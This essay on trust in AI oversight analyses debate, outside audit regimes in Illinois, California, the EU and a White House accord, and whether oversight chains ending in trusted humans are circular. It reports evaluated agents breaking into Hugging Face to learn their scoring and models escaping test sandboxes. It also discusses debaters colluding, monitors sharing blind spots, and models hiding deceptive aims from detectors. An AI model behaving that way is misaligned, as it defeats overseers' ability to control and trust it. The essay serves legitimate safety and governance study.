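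For other claims, the regress moves to a question that is often, but not always, easier. Dividing an argument into steps helps only if people can judge the steps. Zhang and colleagues describe 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined result was unreliable. A step can be hard to judge when it is so short that the judge needs the rest of the argument to understand it.

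Occasional lapses by the judge do limited harm because neither side can predict them. A systematic error is worse because a debater can learn to exploit it. For example, if the judge believes that "natural" remedies cannot interact with warfarin, a debater who discovers this will steer every suitable dispute towards that belief, and the honest side will lose at the final step. Models that debate thousands of times before the same judges will tend to find such beliefs, since training rewards whatever wins. The proofs do not protect against this because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as the definition of what is correct.

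Somebody also has to set the rules for what counts as a step, which documents the debaters may quote and how long they may speak. A debater who needs a forbidden document will lose an argument she should have won. These rules can at least be public, and they are the same for every dispute, so outsiders need to examine them only once.

Finally, the rivals must have opposing interests. Within a debate they do, because one side's gain is the other's loss. But two copies of one model might both prefer an outcome outside the debate, such as the release of a model like themselves, and could let each other's false claims pass. A developer can test for this by planting errors. Honest rivals can also miss a fault. Recchia and colleagues cite evidence that language models often fail to refute subtly wrong programs, even for problems they can solve themselves.

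AI debaters that share a misconception won't disagree about it, so a developer that relies on debate still has to audit a random sample of undisputed answers.

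## Who checks the outside auditors of AI developers

Random audits, planted errors and debates all still require some trust in people the developer chooses. The developer may accept that, but people outside the company also bear the risks of its models and have less reason to trust its experts. Legislators have therefore begun to require outside auditors, and some companies have promised to hire them. The regress then continues outside the company, because someone has to appoint and pay the auditor, decide what she may see, and notice if her work is bad.

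### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026. The House had passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties, but neither required an annual audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

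The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. From January 1, 2028, each must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

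The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience working with frontier model safety specialists, but no official licenses the auditor or approves the choice.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of documents the developer has published with redactions. But the developer may make her read them on its premises and restrict her note-taking and copying. These restrictions help protect secrets, but they also mean she may have no copy of the evidence if someone later questions her conclusions.

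Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. Another clause exempts unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests. Legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, although the Act gives them no clear right to one.

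Illinois has no counterpart to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of financial auditors, and nobody can bar a bad auditor from doing these audits. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the Act, and only the developer pays them, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that dislikes a critical report can hire a different auditor the next year.

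The auditor checks only whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer writes that framework and sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass an honest and careful audit.

### A register and a designation in California

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, neither of which requires developers to be audited. The first sets up a public register. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 1, 2029, only people and firms registered with the state's Government Operations Agency may sell audits of the AI controls that state law requires.

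To register, an auditor describes her services and methods and lists any accreditations. She doesn't have to pass an examination, and the agency must state that registration is not an endorsement. The company under audit may pay her a reasonable fee. She may not audit her own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans them only from seeking or accepting a job there while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could write a lenient report and start discussing a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

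The law gives auditors no right to see anything, though it requires them to describe in their report any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. This rule is useful, but the report goes to the company, and other people can learn of the gaps only if someone shows them the report.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency may then investigate, and can remove her after giving her a chance to correct or contest the problem. If the auditor is an accountant in good standing, the agency notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates separately. California can therefore remove bad auditors, which Illinois cannot, but the process depends on complaints. Most complaints will probably have to come from the auditor's own employees, because outsiders won't have read the report. The law forbids auditors to retaliate against employees who complain.

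The second law lets the same agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. Possible grounds for doing so include conflicts of interest, false statements and cybersecurity lapses. These organisations may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, as long as the fees don't depend on the results. Each year they must tell the agency and the Legislature about their methods and any changes in funding that could affect their independence.

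*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary, so no company has to hire an outside auditor. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have had a state commission publish both minimum and advanced standards for auditors to apply. Under the final law, the agency consults working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors know where a rival might cut corners, but they all benefit if the standards are cheap to meet.

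### The White House accord and the company pledges

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all.

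Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company therefore picks its own auditor, and the accord does not specify what the auditor may see. The auditor reports to the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes any problems. Shareholders elect the board, so a founder who holds most of the votes can replace the directors who are supposed to act on the auditor's findings.

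Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". After a meeting on December 3, the White House later announced that each signatory would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The signatories also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. An auditor who starts in December may therefore be working before her client has settled what standards its controls should meet.

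Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Evaluators who are on site every day can ask follow-up questions and notice things that nobody would think to show a visitor. But they may also come to see the people they assess as colleagues. Because the pledges are voluntary, a company that regretted the arrangement could probably end it, subject to any contract it had signed.

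### Assessment bodies in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has the longest formal chain of checks. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as screening job applicants, the system's provider checks its own compliance. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed one, such as many medical devices. These assessors are called notified bodies because national governments notify the Commission of them. EU legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

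The provider normally chooses the notified body and pays its fees. In a full assessment, the body has a legal right to see the data used to train and test the system. If other methods of checking have failed, it can also demand access to the trained model. A national authority designates and monitors notified bodies, and can suspend or withdraw their designation. If the Commission doubts a body's competence, it can investigate and tell the national government to act. If the government refuses, the Commission can withdraw the designation itself.

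No notified body checks general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, and the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The experts can get access to the model and its source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of all these arrangements, this is the only one where the regulator picks the outside evaluator. But the Commission can order an evaluation only in certain circumstances, such as when the documents it has received are insufficient, so most models may never be evaluated this way.

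### Accreditors who evaluate one another

A national authority may not know how to judge an auditor of AI systems, so the AI Act lets governments give this work to an accreditation body. The body's staff read the auditor's procedures, check her qualifications, watch her carry out an audit, and return at intervals to see whether standards have slipped. Accreditation covers only named types of work, so a laboratory accredited to test toys can't use that accreditation to vouch for software.

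Someone then has to check the accreditors. Under Regulation 765/2008, each EU country has at most one national accreditation body, which may not seek a profit or compete with those of other countries. The bodies evaluate one another through the European co-operation for Accreditation. A team from several countries visits a national body, reviews its files and watches its assessors work. If the body passes, all EU countries recognise its accreditations.

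This is a larger version of Hurwicz's three guards in a circle, with some of the same weaknesses. An evaluator knows that people from the body she criticises may later evaluate hers. All the bodies also apply the same international standard, so they would probably all miss a fault in it. But collusion is harder than among three guards, because the teams are mixed and each national government must also monitor its own accreditation body.

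In AI auditing, competence is likely to be the bigger problem. Peer evaluators can confirm that an assessor followed her procedure for testing a model, but if nobody yet has a reliable procedure for finding a hidden flaw, she could follow hers exactly and still miss it.

The table follows each chain to its last link.

| Arrangement | Who stands above the outside auditor | Last link |
|---|---|---|
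| Illinois audits | The Attorney General, who can penalise only the developer | State courts |
| California register | The state agency, or the Board of Accountancy for accountants | State courts, if an auditor contests her removal |
| California designation | The state agency | The Legislature, which receives the annual reports |
| White House accord | A committee of the company's board | Shareholders |
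| Embedded evaluators | The company's management | The company itself |
| EU notified bodies | A national authority, then the Commission | EU and national courts |
| EU general-purpose models | The Commission | The EU's Court of Justice |

### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published an independent investigation in August. It reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation scored them.

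An outsider who has the agents' messages can check much of this. She can count the messages herself, and if she disagrees about the agents' aims, she can quote the passages that support her view. But the agents were running in OpenAI's evaluation. Any outside investigator had to rely on the company to supply complete records and describe its test setup accurately, because no one can tell from a set of messages which ones are missing. Hugging Face was a second source on the break-in, since it had its own records and had disclosed the attack before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. If the agents had broken only into OpenAI's own systems, there would have been no such source.

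The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, may be able to go further than METR. Baker Botts expects the commission's investigation of several AI companies to compel executives to testify and hand over documents, which METR has no power to do.

In the other case, models from Meta and Google entered outside systems during tests run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for developers. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. This may well be right, since one wrong setting can connect a supposedly isolated test to the internet. But Meta has an interest in blaming its supplier, and Irregular could not neutrally judge its own settings. An investigator would need both companies' records to establish the cause independently. Air accident investigators have a legal right to such evidence, but the state laws and the accord provide no equivalent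 for failed AI tests.

The new laws would also do little to hold an evaluator accountable for such an error. California's register covers audits of compliance with state law, so it would probably exclude tests of what a model can do. An evaluator could lose its designation under SB 813 for a cybersecurity lapse, but only if it had applied for designation. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but most of these are defined by death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a model entering someone's computers without hurting anybody would usually not count. The remaining checks on the evaluator are its contract with the developer, possible lawsuits against either company by the owners of the affected systems, and damage to its reputation.

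One precaution that would take little effort is to have a second team confirm that the test environment is sealed before the test begins. The second team could also make mistakes, but its job would be much smaller than the evaluator's and would have a clear right answer.

### Institutions that expect overseers to fail

Johann Laux, a legal scholar, argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that the law should plan for human overseers who are incompetent or have bad incentives. He takes the idea from democratic theory. Democracies hold elections and divide powers because they expect some officials to abuse their position, and these safeguards allow citizens to trust officials more. Laux proposes six principles for the oversight of AI: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability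 and accountability, and transparency.

Laux was writing about the people who oversee AI systems, but his principles also apply to the auditors above them. One principle, justification, requires overseers to give reasons for their power and their decisions. The Illinois auditor does fairly well on this, because she has to describe her methods and explain any serious deviation. Another principle, periodical mandates, would limit how long she serves. The developer must have an audit every year, but it could keep the same firm for decades or replace that firm after one critical report. A fixed term of several years, which neither side could shorten or extend, would deal with both problems.

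Collective decisions would require more than one auditor to agree, whereas in Illinois a single lead auditor certifies the results. Limited competence, in Laux's sense, refers to limits on an institution's authority, not its staff's skill. California follows this principle by barring auditors from assessing systems they helped design. Justiciability means that people can challenge an overseer's decision in court, but in Illinois members of the public have no right to sue under the Act. Transparency is partial in both states because of the redactions.

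The six principles mainly help against dishonesty and complacency. They also make errors easier to find later, because somebody has written down the reasons, but none of them makes an auditor competent.

### The objection about access and payment

Researchers have proposed audits that go beyond what these laws require. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues describe three ways, from minimal to comprehensive, for an outsider to check whether a company follows its own safety rules. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep but secure access to confidential information. They define four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers who know the level can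 judge how much to trust a clean report, which they can't do if they know only that the company was audited.

The usual objection to outside auditors is that the developer controls what they see and whether they get paid. Suppose an audit brings in $500,000 a year, and the auditor thinks a critical report has a 50% chance of costing her the next four years of fees. A lenient report is then worth $1 million to her on average. If it has only a 5% chance of being exposed, she must stand to lose more than $20 million for an honest report to be in her financial interest. Rules against fees that depend on the result don't change this calculation, because her reward for leniency is next year's contract.

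Advocates of outside audits can respond by proposing to change who chooses the auditor. In Gujarat, a central fund paid randomly assigned auditors, and false reports fell sharply. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a regulator could draw the auditor from a list. Someone could also re-check a sample of audits, which would raise the chance of exposing a lenient report. If that chance rose from 5% to 50%, a potential loss of only $2 million would be enough to deter the auditor.

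Random assignment works less well when few people are qualified. Gujarat's auditors measured smoke with standard equipment, but an auditor of frontier models has to understand systems that only a few companies build. Many of the people who understand these systems have worked for those companies or hope to. Independence rules strict enough to keep out people with friends at the company would also exclude some of the most competent auditors. California's 12-month limit on former employees is a compromise, and nobody has evidence yet that 12 months is the right length.

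Control over access is harder to deal with. A legal right to see the evidence helps, and so does publishing what the auditor asked for and didn't get, because a refusal is informative even if the document stays secret. But an auditor can't ask for a document she doesn't know exists. Employees do know about such documents, which is why the Illinois General Assembly protected staff who work on critical safety incidents if they report dangers or violations. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about their reports.

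### What the last links can judge

Courts can settle whether a company broke a rule, and they can compel testimony and documents that an auditor never saw. They usually act only after harm has occurred or a regulator has brought a case. Judges can rarely tell whether a safety test was adequate, so they hear experts for each side and decide between them. Under SB 813, the fact that an AI system went through a recognised audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit about harm. This stops a weak audit from shielding a developer completely, but the court has to decide how much weight the audit deserves.

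Courts can also hold auditors to account if the law gives auditors enforceable duties. After a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, a patient sued the notified body that had assessed the company's quality system. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such bodies have no general duty to make surprise inspections, but must investigate if they have evidence that a device may break the rules. An auditor who sees no warning signs may therefore have very limited duties. Penalties also have to be large enough to matter. In Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company that the audit rules cover.

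Legislatures can judge whether a whole arrangement is working and rewrite it, but they are poorly placed to judge any particular model or audit. From 2029, Illinois legislators will receive a yearly report that may recommend changes to the Act, but its information about incidents will be anonymous and combined. California's legislators will learn how designated auditors work, but the law does not require a list of the auditors' findings. Companies also lobby legislators, who may weaken a check before it starts.

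Publication lets anyone with the right knowledge look for mistakes, including people no official would have thought to appoint. An outside reader, for example, spotted the faulty formula in FrontierMath's first sample problem. But a redacted audit may leave out the evidence readers need to check its main conclusion. Illinois at least requires the developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why.

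After an executive order of June 2, 2026, the federal government developed a voluntary process for examining frontier models before release, but kept the framework confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Officials may have good reasons to hide details that would help developers prepare for a test. Hiding who carries out the review or what happens to a model that fails is harder to justify, because outsiders need that information to judge the reviewers.

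A reader who finds a fault may still be ignored, as happened with SWE-bench Pro. The new laws do not require a developer to answer a stranger's criticism of its audit.

Voters, whom Hurwicz put at the end of the chain, can judge results they notice, such as a serious accident and how officials responded to it, but not whether an auditor chose the right tests. A near miss that nobody reports will not affect their votes. They also weigh AI alongside taxes, schools and other issues, so an official can neglect the auditors and still win easily.

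Many of the people at risk cannot vote for the officials who enforce the audits. Illinois voters elect the Attorney General who enforces the state's audits, but people in Ohio and India will also use a model that passes an audit there.

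## Is a scheme that ends in trusted humans circular?

Every chain of checks ends in people whom others trust without a further check, and a critic can object that this is circular. To get an honest and competent chatbot, the developer starts with honest and competent overseers. If the developer already knew how to recognise those qualities and preserve them under pressure, it would have solved much of the problem. Otherwise, it may be training the chatbot to please people who have the faults the developer is trying to avoid.

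The objection is strongest when AI systems do some of the overseeing. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a 2026 article in the magazine Transformer, quotes Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher who expects AI to be crucial to alignment research. Alignment is the task of getting AI systems to do what their users want. Carlsmith points out that an AI capable enough to help much with this research could also overpower people. He concludes that "we would need to already have achieved substantive amounts of alignment" to use it safely.

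### An assumption and a circle

An argument can rest on an unproved assumption without being circular. Suppose three pharmacists know that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin, and a developer uses their judgments to train a chatbot. The case for trusting the chatbot assumes that the pharmacists are right. But it isn't circular, because they learned about the two drugs before the chatbot existed and their knowledge doesn't depend on how it turns out. Sextus would still object that the argument stops at an assumption.

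A scheme is circular only if the reason for trusting the overseers depends on the alignment of the system they oversee. The developer can check for this by asking whether the evidence for trusting the overseers would look just as good if the system were badly misaligned. If so, that evidence is no reason to trust them.

This kind of dependence comes in degrees. Suppose a developer thinks a panel of pharmacists is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and gives it an exam. With a correct answer key, a sound panel passes 90% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time, so a pass raises the probability that the panel is sound from 50% to 82%. Now suppose the chatbot wrote the key and may share an unsound panel's misconceptions. With a faulty key, a sound panel passes only 50% of the time, because it loses marks for correct answers, while an unsound panel passes 90% of the time. If the key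 is equally likely to be correct or faulty, a pass raises the probability only to 56%. The pass is still weak evidence that the panel is sound, but only because the developer has some independent reason to think the chatbot's key might be right.

### Who depends on the model

Trusting raters isn't circular if the developer scores them against independently known answers, because their scores would be the same whatever the chatbot was like. The developer still has to assume that the answer key is correct.

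People who rely on a model's summaries and critiques are harder to classify. If the model points a pharmacist to the bleeding warning in a leaflet, she can read the leaflet, so her belief in the warning doesn't depend on the model's honesty. If it condenses 200 conversations into a page that reports no problems, she is trusting it about everything it left out. Such trust can be misplaced even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model had not mentioned but identified immediately when asked.

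A similar difficulty arises when software chooses what people read. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Each week a monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Even if the human reviewers judge those 50 perfectly, they learn almost nothing about the other 99,950, or about the far larger number that were never flagged. If the monitor and the agents share blind spots, the reviewers trust the agents partly because the monitor has missed the agents' failings. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would give the reviewers evidence not selected by the monitor.

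An AI auditor may have learned from the same human feedback as the chatbot it audits. This arrangement isn't circular, because the developer trusts the auditor on the basis of the people who gave the feedback, not the chatbot. But the audit adds little, because the auditor probably learned the same misconceptions as the chatbot. The reasoning becomes circular if the developer cites the auditor's approval as evidence that those people were reliable, because the auditor got its standards from them.

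### Claude's grades for Claude's work

The clearest risk of a circle comes from a model that helps to build or grade its own evaluation. One example is Anthropic's September 2026 estimate of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how the tasks were done, and a separate Claude model then graded how automated they were from 0 to 5.

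At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, it led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It had not reached level 5, full autonomy, in any of the work measured.

Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings, and it calls the index a prototype. It also says that other developers could reproduce the measure with third-party validation, as Campbell reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). A separate grader keeps Claude from grading its own investigation, but it may have the same biases. Transformer describes a study in which language models tended to rate their actions as safer and more correct than they were. A grader with this tendency might rate Claude as having led a task that a person had to rescue. A misaligned model could instead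 have a reason to understate its role, since people might then supervise it less closely.

The index measures how much Claude does, not whether it is aligned, so the circularity is limited. It would matter more if Anthropic used Claude's grades to decide how closely to supervise Claude. To check the grades, a person could grade the 378 categories at the most detailed level without seeing Claude's answers. At 20 minutes each, this would take only 126 hours.

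Human ratings also contain errors. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from similar surveys. But these errors would at least not come from the model under evaluation. The raters also needn't be Anthropic's staff. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

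### Asking less of the people at the top

Even a scheme that isn't circular is useful only if it can start from a weaker assumption than the conclusion it reaches. If the developer had to show that its overseers have good judgment about everything, that would be about as hard as showing the same of the AI.

The shop owner with 1,024 invoices started from much less. She could add up one invoice, and at least one of her bookkeepers was honest. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, thinks judgments about deception can be relatively easy too. He argues that predicting whether a plan will mislead somebody is easier than inventing a plan that will. If so, overseers could keep a model honest without being as good as it is at devising deceptive plans.

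Trust in the pharmacists can be equally limited. The developer can rely on them to say honestly whether a leaflet contains a warning, without relying on their judgment about how cautious a chatbot should be in general. But the developer must then also assume that the small questions together cover everything that matters. A pharmacist might confirm that each of 30 statements in a chatbot's answer is true and miss that none of them mentions the patient's warfarin.

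Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that aligning powerful AI is extremely difficult, gives the harder example of an AI that writes a program to solve a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run the program and see whether it works. It is much harder to establish that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send radio signals. Overseers who answer small questions honestly can therefore confirm what a system does when they test it, but they may not be able to rule out a hidden aim.

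### Whether errors fade or survive

Christiano proposes to oversee systems that are too capable for unaided people to oversee by strengthening the overseers in steps. A person works with many copies of a weak AI assistant, and together they can do more than she could alone. The developer trains a new assistant to do what the team does, gives her many copies of it, and repeats the process. Only the first step relies on people alone. Each later step relies on assistants from earlier steps, so the chain of trust is not circular.

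The overseers can have imperfect values, but they need to produce a corrigible assistant, which roughly means one that helps people find and correct its mistakes and lets them switch it off. Even an assistant with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can predict that she doesn't want it to lie and would like it to understand her better, so Christiano expects it to build successors that do. But an AI that pursued its own slightly wrong version of her values would tend to preserve the error.

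A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose each step adds one unit of error, and the overseers at each step remove a share *k* of the error they inherit. If *d*ₙ is the error after step *n*, then

*d*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *k*)*d*ₙ + 1.

If *k* is 20%, the error levels off at 5 units however long the chain is, whereas if *k* is zero, it reaches 50 units after 50 steps. In this example, it is therefore enough for overseers to correct a fifth of the error they inherit, as long as 5 units of error do no serious harm and don't weaken their ability to correct more.

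Yudkowsky doubts that correction would work on the errors that matter most. In a written exchange with Christiano, he argued that a system doesn't inherit the good intentions of its parts. If thousands of decent people each carried out one small operation of a computer program, perhaps none of them would know what the program was for, and their decency wouldn't make it harmless. He also argued that an AI able to imitate people closely enough for the scheme would already have to be very powerful, so the developer would first need some other way to align it. If he is right, the scheme needs an aligned AI to produce one, which is the most serious form of the circularity charge.

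Christiano replied that the scheme doesn't depend on perfect imitation. The early assistants can be weak and make many mistakes, as long as they don't pursue harmful goals. He agreed that good parts can form a bad whole, so each step has to add ability without adding harmful goals. He would look for hidden goals by having a more capable overseer examine a weaker model's internal workings, and by searching for situations where the model is especially likely to behave badly. He called both problems hard, and said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either proved impossible.

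In terms of the calculation, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about *k* for a hidden aim. If a model conceals its aim from every overseer, *k* is zero, and training it to satisfy overseers may make it better at concealment. Overseers can detect some hidden flaws. The AI agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested did so even on the hardest models, but a detected flaw still has to be removed.

### Overseers in unfamiliar situations

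Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, questions whether the humans at the start of the chain are reliable. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that are unlike their training data or designed to fool them, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. He suspects that these values produce sensible answers in a small range of familiar situations and nearly random ones elsewhere.

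One of his examples is a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious. Few people would trust their instincts about whether the player may shut it down, or whether the answer depends on if she saves the game first, if she means to resume it, or if identical creatures exist in another copy. Keeping the game running forever isn't clearly safe either, because it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

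Some researchers replied that people can notice when a question is strange and stop to reason about it. Explicit reasoning has worked fairly well in conditions very different from the ones humans evolved in. Wei Dai accepts that reasoning and instinct can check each other, but thinks that both can go wrong in the same direction, as they do in cults. A highly persuasive AI could put much more pressure on both than other people do.

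Christiano answers by distinguishing the people who train an AI from the people who use it. A developer can select and train its overseers, and try to use them in ways that avoid their weaknesses. But it can't replace the users, whose wishes the AI is supposed to serve, so their judgment could still lead to disaster even if the AI did what they wanted.

If Wei Dai is right, a scheme that trusts human overseers isn't circular, but its starting assumption that they are trustworthy is false for some important questions. The scheme can become circular later, because a capable AI may create the unfamiliar situations in which their judgment fails. If the overseers stay reliable only as long as the AI doesn't confuse or manipulate them, the reason for trusting them depends on the AI's behavior.

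Wei Dai has suggested that an AI could aim for what idealised people would conclude, such as simulated people in safe and familiar surroundings. Simulating them would take too much computing, so the AI would provisionally learn from real people instead. This might protect the AI's aims if the real overseers went wrong, but somebody would still have to decide whom to idealise and which surroundings count as safe.

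### When AI may be the safer overseer

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, analysed when a developer should hand safety work over to AI. He judges the AI's safety only relative to that of the people it would replace. People leak secrets, make mistakes and start ignoring alarms that go off too often, so keeping them in charge isn't always safer.

Their control may also be only nominal. Clymer imagines AI agents that complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each equivalent to four hours of work. A person who spends 20 minutes checking each task can check 24 in an eight-hour day, or about one in 400.

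Clymer's capability condition requires the AI to outperform the people it replaces in every respect that matters for the work. A developer could test this in part by leaving the AI safety research of 2024 out of a model's training data and seeing whether the model can rediscover the results. His trust condition requires the AI to be more trustworthy than those people. It has to be about as safe as it appeared in tests, and stay that way until the work is finished.

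He expects the trust condition to be harder to verify, and offers four arguments that a developer could combine:

- The agents behave well without faking it, and will keep checking themselves and one another as their tasks become harder.
- They monitor one another so closely that several would have to misbehave at nearly the same time to escape notice.
- AI agents under human supervision have already studied the decision so thoroughly that more human research would be unlikely to change it.
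- Rewards and penalties give the agents as much reason to behave safely as human staff have.

The argument about good behaviour works by induction. People first establish that the agents are safe, and the agents' safety at each stage is the reason to trust their checks at the next. This isn't circular, because the starting point doesn't depend on the later stages. But the argument requires that the agents don't all go wrong together. If they were copies of one model, a single bad idea could spread to all of them, and no agent would be left to object.

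Trusting an AI because it advises people to trust it would be circular if the developer had no other evidence. When AI agents research whether people should trust the AI, Clymer would log everything the agents do and have people inspect samples. A separate team would plant errors or sabotage to test the inspection. The developer's trust would then rest partly on evidence that the agents had not supplied.

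Yudkowsky asked in the comments how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. If an AI learns from their approval, it will learn what convinces them. Clymer answered with a thought experiment. An AI that faithfully simulates three months of a top researcher's work could help create one that simulates six months, then 12, and so on. Each AI would mainly have to check that the next, slightly more capable one wasn't faking its good behaviour. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to play such a researcher would already be dangerous. Clymer agreed that it might be, and said that keeping the first few simulations from being dangerous was most of the problem people had to solve.

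Another commenter objected that ten researchers with three months each can't always do what one researcher can do in a longer period, because some work has to happen in sequence. Clymer said he had chosen the simulations because they were easy to discuss, and that he didn't expect them to be efficient.

Commenters also asked what to do if a detector catches a model planning to deceive its overseers. Training the model until the detector stops flagging it may only teach it to hide its plans. One commenter suggested discarding the model and training a new one by a different method. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate models are honest, and that a detector catches 90% of the 80 deceivers and never rejects an honest model. Eight deceivers remain, so the share of honest models rises from 20% to 71%. A developer that hands its safety work to one of the remaining models still has a 29% chance of choosing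 a deceiver. The developer can't calculate that chance without knowing how many deceivers the detector misses.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is hopeful about a limited version of this handover. He thinks people can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. But alignment researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and no consensus on what would be good enough. Without a benchmark or a consensus, a developer would find it very hard to show that its model can be trusted that much.

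### Overseers who lose practice

Human overseers may become less competent as AI takes over the work they learned from. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writes none of her own. She may eventually lose her feel for strategic omissions from a contract. A pharmacist who only approves a chatbot's answers could lose her skill in the same way, and her successors may never acquire it.

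The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The article cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system was wrong, even though they could have checked the information they needed. This shows that people rely too much on automation, but a pilot can do that without having lost any skill. The article cites no measurements of overseers' unaided performance before and after AI took over their practice.

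Overseers can also fall behind without getting worse, because models improve. According to the World Economic Forum, experts with doctorates correctly answer about 65% of the science questions in GPQA, while the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. When an expert and the model disagree on such a question, the model is more likely to be right. An expert who knows this may stop objecting, even when she is right.

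Human reviewers are also short of time. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. That bottleneck gives a developer an obvious reason to let AI do more of the review, which would remove another source of practice for humans.

The scheme becomes circular if the pharmacist learned what she knows about warfarin from the chatbot, and the people who wrote the exam used to test her did too. Her agreement with the chatbot is then no evidence that either of them is right, even if everyone is honest. Losing skill alone doesn't make the scheme circular, because a pharmacist who is out of practice can still take an exam with an independent answer key, and the developer can retrain or replace her if she fails.

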